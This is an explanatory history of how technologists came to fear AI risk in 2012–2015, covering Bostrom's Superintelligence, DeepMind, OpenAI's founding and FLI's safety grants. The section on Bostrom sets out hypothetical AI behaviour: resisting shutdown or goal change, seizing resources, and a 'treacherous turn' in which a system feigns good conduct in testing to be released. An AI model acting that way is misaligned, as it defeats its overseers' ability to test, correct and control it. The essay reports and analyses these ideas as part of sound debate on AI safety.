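# How technology billionaires took up AI risk in 2014–2015, and whether founding OpenAI helped or harmed safety

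## Background: the argument, the people and the order of events

Between 2012 and 2015, several prominent technologists, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. This danger, called AI risk for short, includes both systems escaping human control and people using advanced AI to do enormous harm. In 2015 Musk funded the first large grant program for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under control. That December, he, Altman and a group of researchers launched OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant as a counterweight to Google.

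Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. The laboratory set up a for-profit company under the original non-profit, closed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019, and released ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, about 15 of its engineers and scientists had left and started Anthropic, now another leading AI company. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tell this history in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people. Well-informed people still disagree about whether these events left the world safer or less safe, and most of the disagreement goes back to an argument that a philosopher published in 2014.

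### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he wrote *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and nobody had built anything close to one at the time.

The argument starts from the possibility that machines will match people at roughly any intellectual task, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A machine at that level could work on designing better machines. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom leaves the date open but expects machines to go from human level to far beyond it quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". He thinks the first system to do so might gain a lead that no rival could close. He compares the position humans would then be in to that of gorillas, whose fate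 now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves.

Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that high ability would not bring good aims with it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis relies on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have the highest level of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on an island. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom adds that a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to build than a human-like set of values.

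The danger comes from what he calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, certain intermediate aims help to reach it: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have a reason to acquire computers without limit, because more computers would let it calculate more decimals. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off or given another goal, because it would then calculate fewer. Such a machine could endanger people without malice, because they use matter and energy that it could use, and they might interfere. A modest goal also offers less protection than one would expect. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had really made 32, as long as doing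 so didn't hinder that goal.

Bostrom concludes from this that people must solve the problem of control before they build such a system, because afterwards it would have both a reason and the means to stop them from putting things right. He argues that testing the machine in a closed environment first would not reliably show that it was safe. He illustrates this with a story in a passage from the book that circulates under the title *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Over years of experience with driverless cars and military robots, people come to believe that smarter machines are safer. A laboratory then tests a general system, finds it more cooperative with each improvement, and releases it. But a weak system with bad goals has the same reason to behave well as one with good goals, because good behaviour gets it released. Bostrom calls the reversal that follows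 a "treacherous turn". It can happen without any long deception. A system built to make its sponsor happy may do so by giving helpful answers and earning money until it can plant electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

The argument concerns what could happen, and its conclusion is weaker than popular versions suggest. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the central thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a "plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of ability and goal are possible, not which goals engineers would produce. Bostrom also concedes that the reasons to seize resources are different for a system surrounded by others of similar power. The treacherous turn raises a further problem, because if good conduct in testing counts for little,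 it is hard to say what observation should reassure anyone.

One premise, that the first superintelligence could determine everyone's future, bears directly on the later quarrels about OpenAI. If it is true, it matters a great deal who builds that system and how much they rush.

### The people and their organisations

Bostrom wrote from a university, but the worry about AI had started earlier, on the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and led a community of readers who called themselves Rationalists. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was one of the first wealthy people to fund work on the subject. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Tallinn and others in 2014.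 Musk gave his grant money through FLI.

Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was a venture capitalist whose fund had invested in SpaceX. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests small sums in new companies and advises them extensively in return for shares. He and Musk became OpenAI's co-chairs. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever left a job as a research scientist at Google to become OpenAI's research director. He was an expert in deep learning, the method behind most AI progress since 2012, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

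They set themselves against Google, and in particular DeepMind, its London laboratory. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was still its chief executive in the summer of 2015 and had been Musk's friend for more than a decade. DeepMind's leader was Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had once been the second-best under-14 chess player in the world.

### DeepMind

In 2010 Hassabis and two colleagues were seeking money to build AGI, when few investors were interested in AI. Yudkowsky, who was known for fearing AGI, introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis, by his own account, spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess to get Thiel's interest. Thiel and his firm became the company's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million). Metz and colleagues report that the founders saw no contradiction in building AGI despite its risks, because they believed that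 understanding those risks made them the right people to guard against them. OpenAI's founders would reason in much the same way five years later.

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. He changed his mind after Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students, one of them Sutskever, auctioned their services in 2012. DeepMind bid and quickly dropped out; Google won at $44 million. With companies as large as Google buying researchers, Hassabis decided that he had to sell. He and his co-founders required that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its work on AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to these conditions. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million. Musk had invested in DeepMind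 to stay close to the technology, and the sale bought him out at a profit but ended that access.

### What the dates rest on

Much of what is known about OpenAI's first months comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. He argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit structure. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury found he had brought the claims too late. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about who was right. But the case put many private emails on the public record, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them with others that OpenAI released in 2024.

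The emails are better evidence than anyone's later recollection, but the parties to a lawsuit selected them, and short extracts can mislead. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI quotes Musk writing on 20 November 2015 that the planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. The extract leaves out the sentence between these two remarks, in which Musk objects that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives".

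The public documents also differ on two points. Fortune (2015) described the laboratory's $1 billion as donated, whereas OpenAI (2015) said that its funders had committed that sum and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The version of OpenAI's statement now on its website says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible".

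The timeline below relies on Metz and colleagues for the private meetings and on the emails for OpenAI's planning. For the public events of 2015, it follows *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), a review of the year published by FLI.

- 2010: Yudkowsky introduces Hassabis to Thiel, Thiel invests, and DeepMind is at work by the autumn.
- May 2012: Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will*.
- About 2012: Hassabis meets Musk and visits SpaceX; Musk soon invests in DeepMind.
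- Autumn 2012: Hinton and his two students publish a neural network that recognises common objects with surprising accuracy; Google then wins the auction for them.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2014: Tegmark, Tallinn and others found FLI.
- July 2014: *Superintelligence* appears in Britain.
- August 2014: Musk writes on Twitter that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
- January 2015: FLI holds an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk gives the institute $10 million for research.
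- 25 May 2015: Altman emails Musk to suggest that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI".
- 24 June 2015: Altman proposes a five-person governing group and a starting team of seven to ten; Musk replies "Agree on all".
- July 2015: Musk and Page quarrel about AI at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley.
- Summer 2015, a few weeks after the party: Musk dines with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley.
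- 14 August 2015: DeepMind's ethics board holds its first meeting, at SpaceX, with Musk present.
- 20 November 2015: Altman outlines a Delaware non-profit called YC AI; Musk asks for independence from Y Combinator.
- 22 November 2015: Musk tells Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding and promises to cover whatever others do not provide.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI launches.

### Counterfactuals, and four views of the episode

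Whether these events made the world safer depends on their net effect, which is the good they did minus the harm, both measured against what would have happened without them (the counterfactual). For example, if a new bakery sells 200 loaves a day, but 150 of them go to people who used to buy their loaf across the road, the town eats only 50 more loaves a day than before. If another baker was about to lease the same premises, the new shop may have added nothing. And if the old bakery starts cutting corners to keep up, the town could end up worse fed, even if the new bread is good.

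The same reasoning applies to Musk's grants, which did good only to the extent that they funded useful work that others would not have funded, or would have funded only much later. It applies even more strongly to OpenAI. If another well-funded rival to DeepMind would have appeared by, for example, 2017, then OpenAI deserves neither full credit nor full blame for the effects of DeepMind having a rival. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Altman had never sent his email, so the evidence has to be indirect: what the founders intended, what other companies were already doing, and how salaries and research changed after OpenAI was founded.

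There are four broad, competing views. One is that the patrons built the field of AI safety. In a review of 2015, Conn wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety when the year began and that by December most accepted the need to consider it, though Conn was writing for the institute that had distributed Musk's money. Another view is that OpenAI was a needed counterweight to Google. In his first email to Musk, Altman argued that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

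Others hold that OpenAI made catastrophe more likely, a charge that dates back to its founding. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record wrote to Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world". Many machine learning researchers thought the warnings about AI were mistaken. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared concern about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri.

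A person can hold more than one of these views, for example that Musk's grants built a field and that OpenAI did more damage than the field could repair. Ng's position differs because, if no catastrophe was ever in prospect, there was hardly any danger for the patrons to reduce or for OpenAI to increase. That would leave only the money to consider, and the attention that might have gone to nearer problems such as unemployment, which Ng considered the biggest challenge AI posed.

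## How leading technologists came to worry about AI, 2012–2015

When *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, several of the people who would later act on its argument had already encountered the idea. Some had heard it from people they knew, and some had invested in companies trying to build AGI. How each of them came to worry matters for judging whether the fear would have arisen without the book. It might never have if the book was its only source, but it probably would have if people reached it separately and earlier.

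### Thiel and Tallinn

Thiel and Tallinn came first. Both had given money to Yudkowsky's institute years before Bostrom's book.

Thiel's stake in DeepMind is poor evidence that he feared AI, though. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others wanted to. By late 2012 he would not invest more, because he thought the company had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. If he had invested mainly to keep watch over a dangerous technology, he would have had more reason to stay involved as it began to work. Tallinn's motives are clearer, since he gave to non-profits that studied the danger and helped to found one.

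### Musk

Musk's concern about AI goes back to a 2012 lunch with Hassabis. They had met at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised, and Hassabis then toured the SpaceX factory. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk explained why he wanted to settle Mars.

Accounts differ on what Hassabis replied. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes Musk listing disasters that human consciousness might survive if there were a colony on Mars, such as a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis said the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. In Isaacson's version AI is another reason to go to Mars, whereas in the other it could make Mars useless as a refuge.

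The two accounts agree about Musk's reaction. He fell silent, for almost a minute according to Isaacson, and Metz and colleagues write that he had not thought of that danger before. Both accounts date from 2023, and Isaacson's draws on Hassabis's recollection, so the exact words are uncertain. But Musk almost certainly heard the idea in conversation, about two years before Bostrom's book.

Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind, which Isaacson describes as a way to monitor the company's work. Metz and colleagues add that he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, which suggests that this was more than an ordinary investment. But the money also paid for the research that worried him. Within weeks he was telling Page about DeepMind. The *Book review* says he bragged about his stake and suggests that this may have helped prompt Google's purchase.

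Accounts differ on when Musk began arguing about the danger. Isaacson places his quarrel with Page at a birthday party in 2013, two years before the one that Metz and colleagues describe. If Isaacson is right, Musk was warning that machines might make humans extinct a year before *Superintelligence* came out. Musk's concern was also reported at the time. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, links to a story that The Verge ran on 18 June 2014 about his worry that AI research could produce a real "Terminator". By then he had a second investment in the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, a news report from that August, he had put money into Vicarious, a San Francisco company that hoped to match human vision, language and control of movement.

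Musk's best-known warning came that summer on Twitter. He recommended Bostrom's book, wrote that "we need to be super careful with AI", and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Metz reproduces the tweet with a time of 10:33 pm on 2 August. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) dates it 3 August, almost certainly because of a difference in time zones. Pasick also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

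Newcomb (2014) noted in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that the American edition was not due until 1 September. Musk was therefore advertising a book that most of his American followers could not yet buy in a shop. The tweet also sent reporters looking for people who worked on the problem, but they found few. In a notice titled *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge recorded that the press had named only CSER and Bostrom's institute.

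In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people were "summoning the demon" with AI. *Will the machines take over*, a Christian Science Monitor article from that month, reported that he called for governments to begin regulating AI development. He also said that HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. According to the article, he had also recommended a book other than Bostrom's, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

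Other technologists tried to talk Musk out of this view. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, had Musk to dinner with two other Facebook executives and two researchers from the company's new AI laboratory, including its head, Yann LeCun, who had helped to develop modern neural networks. LeCun told Metz that Musk would not change his mind, and that Musk said, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The request was consistent with his warnings, because Bostrom's argument concerns general systems much more capable than a car's software. But it shows that Musk did not mean those warnings as a reason to avoid working on AI.

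Isaacson reports that Musk met one-to-one with President Obama in May 2015, explained the risk of AI and suggested regulation. By Musk's account, Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it. Musk told a jury about the meeting in 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), but his word is the only evidence of what the two men said.

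He also testified that he had worried about AI for years before 2015 (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). This testimony helped his case, which depended on his having founded OpenAI for the public good. Nobody in court had much reason to challenge it, since the judge had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (The Gleaner, 2026).

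The statements from 2014 are better evidence, because Musk made them before OpenAI existed. They all came after Google announced in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, despite Musk's attempt to stop the sale, and resentment may well have made him more outspoken. But resentment can't explain why he invested in DeepMind in 2012, or why he kept raising AI risk with Page before the sale.

### Altman

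It is harder to say what changed Altman's mind, because the main evidence is two posts on his own blog. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (6 March 2015) dates the second post to that week, and the first had come out shortly before.

Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as the release of an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. His account of how a machine would kill everyone is close to Bostrom's, but he added his own comparison to humans washing bacteria off their hands without wishing the bacteria ill.

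He also had his own reasons. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often score well on their "fitness function", the measure of success they are built to maximise, in ways nobody predicted. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing.

Altman was much less sure about timing. He wrote that it was hard to have a strong opinion about whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He thought human intelligence might be a small number of algorithms running with a lot of computing power, in which case people could be "one algorithm away", but they could also be completely off track. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that the machine would be very dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or far off.

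Altman's posts suggest what had persuaded him. He called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". In a footnote to the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, had both done better than he expected. His examples were systems that captioned photographs of complex scenes and systems that beat people at video games new to the software. He was surprised that most people were so unimpressed. For readers who wanted to guess a date, he suggested working out when a computer could simulate a brain with 100 trillion connections whose cells fire five times a second on average, or roughly 500 trillion signals a second.

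The people Altman thanked for reading drafts of his posts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He "especially" thanked Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who would lead the work on GPT-3, a large language model, at OpenAI before leaving to help start Anthropic. So by early 2015 Altman was discussing AI risk with people who had thought about it longer than he had, although the posts don't show whether those conversations started his concern or followed from it.

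Seeing deep learning work can't fully explain the worry, because other people who saw it reacted the opposite way. Metz and colleagues describe Page watching DeepMind's program play Atari games and wanting to buy the company. LeCun, who worked on the technology himself, spent an evening telling Musk not to worry. Altman saw similar results and thought a danger was getting closer. Most likely, people who already found arguments like Bostrom's plausible took the results to mean the danger would come sooner, while those who didn't were excited by them.

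In the second post Altman asked the American government, and every other government, to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought this would take a new agency, and he proposed five things for the regulations to do:

- Watch progress. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how, and governments would look out for groups training such a system elsewhere.
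- Require safeguards past a certain level of ability. Developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, have outsiders review parts of the code, and get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement.
- Set operating rules for the first superhuman system. It must not harm humanity, it should detect rival systems without acting against them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
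- Fund research generously at groups that comply, especially groups working on safety.
- Begin planning how people and such machines could live together in the long run, perhaps by merging.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the operating rules. He expected the safeguards to catch only accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. Bostrom had made a similar point about testing a machine in a closed environment. Altman wanted work on the technical problems to start at once, though he thought the machine was probably decades away.

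He wrote in the post that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such system would matter so much. At this stage he meant that governments should do this, but less than three months later, on 25 May, he wrote to Musk proposing that Y Combinator start its own project.

### Gates and Hawking

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said much less. He commented during an online "Ask Me Anything" session on 28 January 2015 (Gocek, 2015). The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, quotes him as being "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence" and not understanding why some people were not concerned. These passing remarks don't show how he came to the view or how much he had thought about it.

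The physicist Stephen Hawking was often named alongside Musk and Gates. In May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, he put his name to a newspaper article warning about advanced AI. That December he told the BBC that advanced AI "could spell the end of the human race", and headlines repeated the phrase for years. The FAQ quotes him, then Gates, then Musk, and only then Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and the only AI researcher among the four. Hawking's fame made the warning hard to ignore, but his support was little evidence that it was right, since he had no special knowledge of how AI systems work.

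### What the book added

*Superintelligence* cannot have been what first worried Musk about AI. Before it was published, he had invested in DeepMind because of the danger, argued with Page about it, and voiced his "Terminator" worry in public. Thiel, Tallinn and Hawking also took up the subject before the book came out. Gates's remarks don't show whether the book first prompted his concern.

If the book changed anyone's mind, it was most likely Altman's. It is the only book he recommended in the posts, and his central argument follows it closely. But he called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic", which suggests he had already seen other work on it, and some of his reasons came from his own time in an AI laboratory. Bostrom seems more likely to have organised and strengthened a worry Altman already had than to have created it.

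The book's larger effect was probably to let people discuss AI risk in public without embarrassment. Before it, much of the writing on the subject was online, by Yudkowsky and his readers. This was a long, careful treatment by an Oxford philosopher, and an executive could recommend it in a single sentence, as both Musk and Altman did. Metz wrote in 2018 that the book had an "outsized" effect on the discussion, adding that some would call it fear-mongering. In the same article, Allan Dafoe, who directed a programme on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, said people could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction".

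Dafoe was not a neutral judge of his colleague's book, and by 2018 there were other reasons for the change he described. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years before most researchers expected it. Musk also helped the book find readers. His tweet told his followers about it before its American release, and newspapers that covered the tweet explained what was in the book. Without Bostrom, Musk would very probably have kept warning about AI, given what he was already saying in June 2014, but he would have had less to cite. The book would have been much slower to reach people who don't read philosophy if Musk hadn't tweeted about it.

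### From worry to action

The table shows whether each man had worried in private, warned the public, paid for safety research or taken further action by the end of 2015. These steps require different levels of commitment. "Action" here means starting or funding an organisation, or pressing a government directly. A dash means there is no good evidence of that step by then.

| | Private concern | Public warning | Money for safety research | Action |
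|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Before the book | Before the book | Before the book | Co-founded FLI, 2014 |
| Thiel | Unclear | Unclear | Before the book, to Yudkowsky's institute | Among OpenAI's first funders, December 2015 |
| Musk | 2012 | June 2014 | $10 million, January 2015 | Met Obama, May 2015; co-founded OpenAI, December 2015 |
| Hawking | By May 2014 | May 2014 | – | – |
| Gates | By January 2015 | January 2015 | – | – |
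| Altman | By early 2015 | Early 2015 | – | Co-founded OpenAI, December 2015 |

Altman went from warning about AI to building a laboratory in under a year, without first donating to safety research. Gates's and Hawking's public support may have helped the cause a good deal, but the table lists them only as having spoken about it. Musk's gift stands out because the field had so little money. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes at about $1 million each. At that rate, his gift equaled about five years of their combined spending.

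## The case that the patrons built a research field

Musk's $10 million could not have created a research field without researchers willing to apply for it. People who count the episode a success argue that the patrons and organisers also attracted such researchers. Between January and July 2015, FLI held a conference, persuaded leading AI researchers to sign an open letter, and ran a grant competition that drew nearly 300 applications. FLI and its president, Tegmark, make this case, as does Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that GiveWell set up with the foundation Good Ventures. Malay Mail (2015) quotes Tegmark describing a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Until then, he said, all the investment had gone into making the systems more intelligent.

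### The Puerto Rico conference

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to *2015*, FLI's newsletter about its own year (Conn, 2015). Tallinn paid for the meeting. FLI kept reporters out and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission, so that AI researchers could talk frankly with people who were worried about their work.

Some of those researchers had helped to plan the event. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind among the scientific organisers, as well as research directors from Google and Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Only one of the five sessions, on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", was mainly about Bostrom's argument. Bostrom and Musk both spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.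 The rest of the programme covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, which probably made it easier for researchers to attend without seeming to endorse the most alarming claims.

Conn writes that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the open letter by the end. But many participants needed no persuading. Going by the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), roughly a quarter already worked for FLI, CSER, or Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's institute, or had helped found one of these.

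### The open letter

The text they signed was mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI is progressing steadily, that its potential benefits are huge, and that research on avoiding "potential pitfalls" is important and timely. It says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but does not mention superintelligence, extinction or catastrophe.

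The letter's boldest claim was that AI research should include responsibility for the effects of its systems as well as for their ability. Until then, the signatories wrote, the field had focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". For example, a good planning algorithm works equally well for delivering parcels and for aiming missiles, and its inventor could leave that choice to others. The signatories' proposal would make safety part of AI research, where before it had mostly been a complaint from outside the field.

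The Future of Life Institute (FLI) attached a longer document on research priorities, which drew on the discussions in Puerto Rico and went further than the letter. One grant proposal summarised in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* cites the document's call for research on systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Researchers could therefore sign the letter for its modest request, while those who feared superintelligence could cite the attachment in support of their own work.

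The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the main American scholarly society for AI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and FLI's page now shows 11,251. The best-known signatories mattered more than the total, and included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in deep learning, as well as the society's president and the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook.

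### From a gift to 37 projects

FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. He had already been worried for more than two years, but the program benefited because he could present himself as backing the experts.

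The competition moved fast, with a call for proposals on 22 January and a 1 March deadline for short applications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. Expert reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, and FLI invited these teams to send full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, much as they do for American government science agencies. A panel then ranked the proposals and met in late June to choose the winners. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one in eight of the applicants, and said they would share about $7 million. Its website now gives the total as $6.5 million.

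Musk had limited his contribution to this first round to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, had been in Puerto Rico. He and Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, read the short applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy also feared that rejection would discourage talented applicants from working on the subject. It thought this mattered more than usual because the competition was the first to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety work.

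There was also a practical obstacle, because Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, while applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. If the panel gave $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects and $1.5 million to three-year projects, $500,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years, and the round would distribute $5 million instead of $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could pay for short projects. Lempel also helped some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

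Open Philanthropy had another motive, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. As a possible donor, it expected FLI to give it more say in the process. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 applications to advance to the second round. Ten did, most likely because of his support, and four of those won grants.

### What the projects did

The largest grant for which FLI announced a figure was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Bostrom, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, expected the grant to help Oxford form the world's largest group working on the benefits and dangers of machine intelligence.

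At Yudkowsky's institute, Benja Fallenstein led a project on how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human interests. Part of the project concerned "corrigible" agents, which would let their programmers correct mistakes and would lack the usual reason to resist a change of goal. Nobody knew how to build one, so the researchers proposed to study very simple mathematical models of such agents, hoping to learn where the difficulties lay.

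Another researcher looked for a compromise between a machine that asks permission for everything, which is slow, and one that pursues its goal unsupervised, which is dangerous. The proposed system would predict what its human operator would decide if asked, and then do that. The researcher acknowledged that the system might predict wrongly and that the operator might not understand a complicated case well enough to judge it.

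Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, tried to work out when human-level AI might arrive. It compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps in progress. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that the project's $49,310 grant would help pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project published its findings online as it went.

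Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, gives the example of a program that makes unusually good profits on the stock market. A person could ask the program for its reasons and find out whether any of its trades were illegal. Heather Roff's project studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". It received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

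By April 2017 FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the program and 87 workshops that grant holders had organised or attended. These figures show that the researchers were active, but not whether their work was good. Open Philanthropy named few projects in its 2017 review, to avoid damaging reputations, so readers can't match most of its judgments to particular grants. It did single out a program-supported workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field grow.

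### How much of it was about AI risk?

Critics can object that much of the money went to work with little connection to catastrophic risk. The projects included a study of who should pay when a robot causes harm, and a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs. One grant went to an organisation that teaches rational thinking, and another to its summer school. FLI had said most of Musk's gift would support technical research, but technical work was not always about safety either. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

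Relevance can be hard to judge, though. One team wanted to improve software that writes programs from a user's description. If a user asked for a word beginning with "a", such software might return just "a", which fits the request but is no use to them. This work could pass for ordinary computer science under a fashionable label, but it also addresses a small, harmless version of the problem Bostrom feared, in which a machine does exactly what someone asked and not what they wanted.

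Open Philanthropy replied that nobody could yet know which research would matter, so it made sense to bring in people from many backgrounds. That is a good reason to fund several technical approaches. It is a weaker reason for a meeting about jobs, which had little to do with keeping advanced AI under control, though it would have been useful for other reasons.

Daniel Dewey's 2017 review suggests that about a third of the 37 projects were clear successes as investments in the field. Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help it grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the program. He was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good,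 and he thought the recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because he had not studied the projects in depth. He was also not independent, since he had helped run the competition for FLI before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Both facts make his praise less convincing but his criticisms more convincing, because he had little reason to invent faults.

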